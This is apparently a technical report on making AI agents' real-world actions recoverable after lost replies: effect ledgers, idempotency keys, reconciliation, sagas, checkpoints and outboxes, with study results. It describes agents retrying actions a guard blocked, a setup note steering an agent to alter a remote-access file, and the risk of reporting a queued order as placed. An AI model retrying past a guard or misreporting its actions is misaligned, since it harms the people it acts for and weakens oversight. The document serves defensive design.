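Even serious effects can go unnoticed by the people they harm. Of the organizations affected by Anthropic's first three incidents, the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company identified in August. It then searched roughly 481 million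 transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Few people who use a shopping agent could search their records in this way, and duplicate orders would be harder to search for. A shop could look for identical orders placed from the same account a few minutes apart, but some buyers want two parts, and its records may look the same whether or not the second order was intended.

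## Records, keys and delayed release

An agent that restarts after the timeout may have only its task description and a basket page that looks as if nothing has happened. An *effect ledger* supplies the missing history by recording the effects the agent has attempted and committed. The program that runs the agent keeps this record separate from the screen and the model's working memory, so a page reload, a summary or a crash doesn't erase it.

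### One entry for each intended effect

Each entry covers one effect that the agent means to cause, however many attempts it takes.

| Field | Entry for the part order |
|---|---|
| Intent | buy one replacement part for the machine |
| Target | the shop, the buyer's account, the part number, 120 pounds |
| Request identifier and key | attempt 1, key K7 |
| Time sent | 10:00:00 |
| Status | unknown |
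| Evidence | timeout at 10:00:30; order list empty at 10:02 |
| Who is affected | the buyer, the shop's warehouse |
| How it can be undone | cancel before dispatch or return within 14 days; the shop issues the refund |

Each attempt has a new request identifier but uses the same key, because the key belongs to the intent. An entry is *planned* until just before the program sends the request, when it is marked *sent*. It becomes *confirmed* when evidence shows that the effect exists, and *unknown* when the reply is missing or unclear. If the shop reports that it has permanently rejected the request, the entry goes back to *planned*.

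An effect is *compensated* when a later action has made up for it. If the buyer returns the part, the program marks the order as compensated and adds an entry for the refund, but keeps the original entry. The refund request can time out too, so it needs its own key and status.

The last field needs more than a "reversible" label. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the usual tool labels leave out the reverse action, who is authorized to perform it, what it costs and how long it remains possible.

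The program should fill in the identifiers itself, because models don't always copy them correctly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a guard that blocks a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. With the guard in place, 4.9 percent of decisions still led to an unsafe write when it used the number the model had written in its request, and none did when it used the number the program had saved. In 43.7 percent of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown.

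### Writing the entry before sending the request

*LogAct* (2026) explains that a database that uses *write-ahead logging* writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the data. After a crash, the database can use the log to finish or undo the work.

Suppose the agent's program crashes ten seconds after the press and loses the agent's history.

| Time | Event | Status in the ledger |
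|---|---|---|
| 09:59:50 | the agent decides to buy the part, and the program creates the entry and key | planned |
| 10:00:00 | the program saves the new status, then presses "Place order" | sent |
| 10:00:10 | the program crashes | sent |
| 10:05:00 | the program restarts and finds an entry with no result | unknown |
| 10:05:20 | the agent opens the order list and finds one matching order | confirmed |

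Without the ledger, the restarted agent would see a full basket and order again. If the order list had been empty, the entry's status would have stayed unknown, because the request might still have been in flight.

Writing the entry only after the reply arrives would defeat its purpose.

| When the program crashes | Entry written before sending | Entry written after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| just before the request leaves | the agent checks for an order that can't exist | the agent correctly places the order |
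| between the request and the reply | the agent checks | the agent orders again, perhaps creating a duplicate |
| after the reply but before saving the result | the agent checks and finds the order | the agent orders again and creates a duplicate |

Writing first sometimes costs an unnecessary check, which is much cheaper than a second part.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a program that follows this rule. Its test kills the program at fixed points before, during and after a tool call. On restart, every call must have either its real result or the note "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or the program must refuse to continue until a person resolves the matter. One remaining weakness is that a call that never started also gets the "unknown" note after a crash. The program also hands each log entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the entry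 should survive a program crash but might not survive a power cut.

Some systems, such as Temporal and Restate, save the result of each step and replay those results after a crash, so the workflow skips the steps it has finished. *LogAct* argues that these systems assume a fixed sequence of steps and explicit compensating actions, whereas a model chooses its steps as it goes.

A log kept on the agent's side cannot show what the shop did. *L3M* (2026) presents an agent runtime that records every effect before it happens, but notes that the effect and the record of its result are separate operations. If a crash occurs between them, the provider still has to reconcile the call or accept a repeat safely.

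*UndoBench* tested a local journal that could not query the outside services. On tasks the agent could complete when there were no faults, the journal method recovered from lost replies 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for naive retrying, and produced duplicates nearly as often. When the journal couldn't establish the outcome of an action, the method retried anyway, up to a limit. Recording an outcome as unknown is useful only if it stops the agent from retrying in that situation.

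### One key for each intent

If the shop handles idempotency keys correctly, the agent can resolve an unknown entry by repeating the request with the saved key. The earlier proof shows why this produces one order. The remaining difficulty is making sure that every attempt uses the same key.

Some systems calculate the key from the request. Mansoor and colleagues combine the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded timestamp into a hash, a short code computed from the input. If the timestamp is rounded down to ten minutes, an order sent at 10:09:50 and repeated at 10:10:20 gets two different keys. *UndoBench* leaves out the time and uses the task, tool and arguments, so the key stays the same after a restart. But two identical purchases in one task would share a key, and the shop would ignore the second even if the buyer wanted both. If a model rewords an email before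 resending it, a key based on the text changes too. A program avoids all three problems by creating a random key once, when it plans the effect, and saving it in the ledger.

Keys also expire. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours. The program can use the ledger's "time sent" field to check whether a key has expired.

A key has no effect if the service ignores it. In *UndoBench*, only three of the twelve test tasks used services that tracked keys. With keys attached, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from 33.2 percent of lost replies across all twelve tasks. When every service honored keys, recovery rose to 97.2 percent and duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses before the first tool call. An agent that clicks buttons on a web page usually can't attach a key.

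Keys on individual calls also don't repair a half-finished operation. *UndoBench* interrupted four workflows while a service was still making its changes, and neither naive retrying nor keys recovered any of them. Checking before retrying recovered 25.9 percent, all in the one workflow where a public query showed the partial result. In another workflow, Git left behind a lock file that blocked every further attempt. The agent needs a way to see the partial state, as well as permission and a tool to repair it.

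### Status queries and reconciliation

A status query looks up one request by its identifier. This can be more informative than reading a list, but only if the reply is final. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* separates a query's accuracy from its finality, since an order may still appear after a correct "no order" reply, and "received" doesn't mean "completed". The evidence field should therefore record the source, the time and the exact status, so that the program doesn't later treat "received" as confirmation.

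In the same four *UndoBench* workflows, checking before a retry raised recovery from 43.1 to 75.0 percent when the reply was lost. It made almost no difference when the failure came before any change. The researchers added this method after the main study.

*Reconciliation* compares the whole ledger with the provider's records, as a business compares its books with its bank statement.

| In the ledger | In the shop's records | Likely meaning |
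|---|---|---|
| one unknown entry | one matching order | the order succeeded |
| one confirmed entry | two matching orders | a duplicate |
| no entry | one order | somebody else ordered, or the agent acted outside the ledger |
| one unknown entry | no order after the last possible arrival time | the request failed |

Reconciliation can find a duplicate order caused by repeated delivery of the same request, even though the agent saw only a success message. It works best when the shop stores the agent's request identifier with the order. Otherwise, a colleague's purchase of the same part may look like the agent's own. Because reconciliation happens after the order is placed, the duplicate may already have shipped by the time it is found.

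### Compensation and sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced *sagas* in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an operation that compensates for its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

Suppose the agent orders the part, books a technician to fit it and emails the machine's users, and then the technician cancels. The agent can cancel the order and send a correction, but it can't make the users forget the first email. These compensating actions may also fail or cost money.

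The agent also needs to know what it is compensating for. If it tries to cancel the part order after the timeout, the shop may reply that there is nothing to cancel. The original request could then arrive and create an order that the agent believes it has dealt with.

SagaLLM, a framework by Chang and Geng, uses a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model can get either wrong. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS system keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out and has a separate agent reverse them. An agent may also pass part of a task to another company's agent, which may not know the compensating action or have permission to use it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) therefore proposes including that action in the token that grants the other agent its authority.

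According to Zhai and colleagues, a better model or prompt can't make an action easier to undo once it has happened. That requires a change to the tools or the workflow, such as adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

### Checkpoints and rewinding

A checkpoint saves an agent's state so that the agent can return to it after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and workspace files together. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short memory of what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the memory. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. Restoring the context without the files gave a success rate of only 43.9 percent, because the abandoned attempt's changes stayed in place.

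The same mismatch occurs with the part order, since AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. As with any restart, the order remains but the press disappears from the context, unless the short memory includes it. The ledger must also be outside the workspace, because AgentRewind removes files created after the checkpoint and reverts later changes to older files. ACRFence, which Waghmare and Sufi cite, records irreversible effects to restrict retries after a restore.

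Rewinding one step can also conflict with later work the agent has already committed. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds a meeting time and sends invitations, then learns that it used an out-of-date calendar. Software can easily restore and rerun the search step, but the new search may rule out the time given in the invitations.

DART permits a local rollback only if no committed later step has used the output and the reviewed rules for that step allow it. In an audit of 47 recovery events, it allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers found no mistakes in either group. When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task. A full rerun is safe only if repeating the task's outside effects does no harm, although Yang and colleagues describe it as safe. Without keys, a rerun could send every participant another invitation.

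### Holding effects in an outbox

All these mechanisms deal with effects that may already have left the agent's system. An *outbox* delays effects before they leave. The agent puts a message or order in a queue, and the program sends it only after checking the task.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built such a system around the point where an agent calls its tools. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message to a team's Slack channel. Each step looks routine, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

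1. It opens a transaction for the whole task and records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. The summary therefore remains linked to the secret even if the exact key no longer appears in it.
2. It writes the note to *shadow state*, a private copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can see them.
3. It puts the Slack message in the effect outbox with its destination, content, links to earlier results, authorization, idempotency key and release status.
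4. It validates everything together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.
5. If the transaction passes, Cordon saves a list of the planned changes, copies the approved files to the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the files and cancels the messages.

For the part order, a validation rule could compare the outbox with the buyer's request and catch an agent that had queued two orders. The rule could not prevent a reply from being lost after release.

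When Cordon restarts after a crash, a person has to review any command that was interrupted partway through. Messages still waiting in the outbox stay there. Cordon resends a message it has already dispatched only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the case for audit or compensation. *VirtualSet* (2026) notes that outboxes in general ensure that a message goes out at least once, so the receiver still has to recognize repeats.

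### What Cordon intercepted

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. The risks included leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletion. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14 before they took effect, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

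In one case, a setup note led the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper command that added data to a file controlling remote access to the computer. A defense that saw only the note and the command's name had little basis for blocking it. Cordon ran the command in shadow state, detected the change to the file and blocked it.

The perfect score calls for some caution because the researchers built the workflows around risks that develop over several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch. They also tested adapted versions of the other defenses' strategies, not the complete products. The workflows concerned forbidden effects, so the score doesn't measure how well Cordon prevents duplicate orders after lost replies. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

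Cordon can't recall an effect after releasing it, and it can't stage changes made by a plugin that bypasses it or a tool whose effects it can't observe. For these, it can only block the operation or keep a record for later investigation.

### What four systems assume about outside services

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether the system can reverse or delay them. For a holiday booking, Atomix reserves the flight and hotel immediately and gives the agent their real confirmations. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

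Atomix released none of 500 test emails that should not have gone out, and all 500 in a matching valid set. A saga released 400 of the invalid emails, because it could act only after sending, and a system that replayed from checkpoints released 200. Atomix's result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the irreversible effect, Atomix released 300. If a task contains two irreversible effects and the first succeeds but the second fails, Atomix can only report the partial result.

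*Evidence-Guided Recovery* instead plans around a service's existing limitations. Its controller keeps track of every hidden state that fits the replies so far, and rejects any action that would add a violation in even one of them. After an empty order list, it would refuse to repeat the part order without a valid key, however unlikely a duplicate seemed. The earlier cost calculation allowed repeating the order if a duplicate cost less than 2.5 times as much as a missed order. The controller's stricter rule suits a large payment better than a cheap, returnable part.

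| System | What it assumes about outside services | What happens to the part order after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | every call passes through an adapter with correct labels, keys and undo actions | a repeat is safe only if the shop also recognizes the key |
| AgentRewind | nothing, because it restores only the context and workspace | any order remains |
| DART | failures are visible, and people have reviewed which effects allow a rollback | it may block a rollback but doesn't find out whether the order exists |
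| *Evidence-Guided Recovery* | a supplied model covers every possible outcome and delay | it checks, waits, safely repeats the request or asks a person |

The model that *Evidence-Guided Recovery* requires is a strong assumption, since few shops publish how long their requests can be delayed. Even with this information, elaborate planning did not complete more tasks than simple rules. Across 37 cases, four policies each completed 28 with certainty. Planning did help two small language models, which completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and 9 with only the evidence. The same safety check blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions.

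### How to word a refusal

When a guard program blocks an action, the wording of its explanation to the model affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues studied 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In each case, the situation had changed after the agent checked it, so the action was no longer safe and the guard blocked it. They then gave the model one of four notices and recorded whether it tried again.

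| Notice to the model | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| the version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| the version changed, with the true current state | 26.6% |
| a required condition failed, with the true current state | 5.2% |
| which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the drop in retries came from supplying the true state and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Retry rates also varied widely between models. When given the true state but told only that the version had changed, Llama-3.2-3B retried after 86.7 percent of blocks and Qwen3-4B after 1.2 percent.

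These were small open models, and the guard stayed on whatever they tried, so the notice mainly reduced wasted attempts. After a timeout, the program also has no true state to supply. For the part order, a suitable notice would be "Blocked: an order sent at 10:00 may still arrive." The notice should not say that the program will check for requests in flight if the program can't, since a similar promise in LIMBO made GPT-6 Sol less cautious.

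### Costs of keeping records and waiting

Delay can change the result of a task. While an order waits in an outbox, the price may rise or someone else may buy the last part in stock. In Cordon's test, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average when the system approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. Rejecting risky requests shortened the average to 23.6 seconds by ending runs early. Waiting for a human approver who is away would add much more time.

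The approval workload depends on which effects need a person's approval. The 45 risky workflows produced between 36 and 45 approval requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 writes a day and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every write would take 100 minutes, and people might stop reading the requests carefully. If only ten of the writes are hard to undo, approving just those would take five minutes.

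Some tasks can't continue without a real reply. The agent can draft an email while the order is in the outbox, but it can't book the technician until the shop gives a delivery date. *Kairos* (2026) also distinguishes effects that can wait from those that block the agent until a response arrives. A made-up "queued" reply helps only if the next step doesn't depend on what the reply says. Otherwise, the program should check everything it can, then release the order as a separate step and continue once the shop provides the delivery date. The agent also must not report a queued order as placed.

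Logs create a privacy risk. AgentRewind's log contains model inputs and outputs, tool calls, and tool results, which could include private emails or medical records. An effect ledger can hold much less, such as a message's recipient and a hash of its text, but a person asked to resolve an unknown outcome couldn't then read what the agent had sent. One compromise is to encrypt the text and delete it once the idempotency key has expired, the return period has passed, and reconciliation has found nothing wrong.

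### When to report the outcome as unknown

The agent should stop and ask when it has no valid key for the original request and can't rule out that the effect exists or is on its way. If the service has a known limit on delays, the agent can first wait until that limit has passed, if the task's deadline allows. An owner could also authorize a retry in advance when a duplicate would be cheap and easy to return, but the agent shouldn't assume that permission.

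Some services offer neither keys nor queries, such as a contact form that keeps no copy. With these services, the agent can send the message once, record the outcome as unknown if no confirmation arrives, and ask. Meanwhile, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery* recommends that a handoff include past requests, their known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work, the permitted next steps and the resources used. For the part order, the agent could report that it sent one order at 10:00, that the shop's list was still empty at 10:05, and that ordering again might cost another 120 pounds. It should also state that the machine still needs its part.

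The buyer may know no more than the agent, although they may be able to see a card payment that the agent can't. The shop's staff may be able to find a delayed request and cancel it. If the staff can't do either, the buyer has to choose whether to risk ending up with two parts or with none. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* makes a similar point about a lost deposit, where no compensating action exists and the system should give the user a decision instead of a rollback. The program should record the buyer's choice in the ledger but leave the original entry as unknown until evidence shows what happened.
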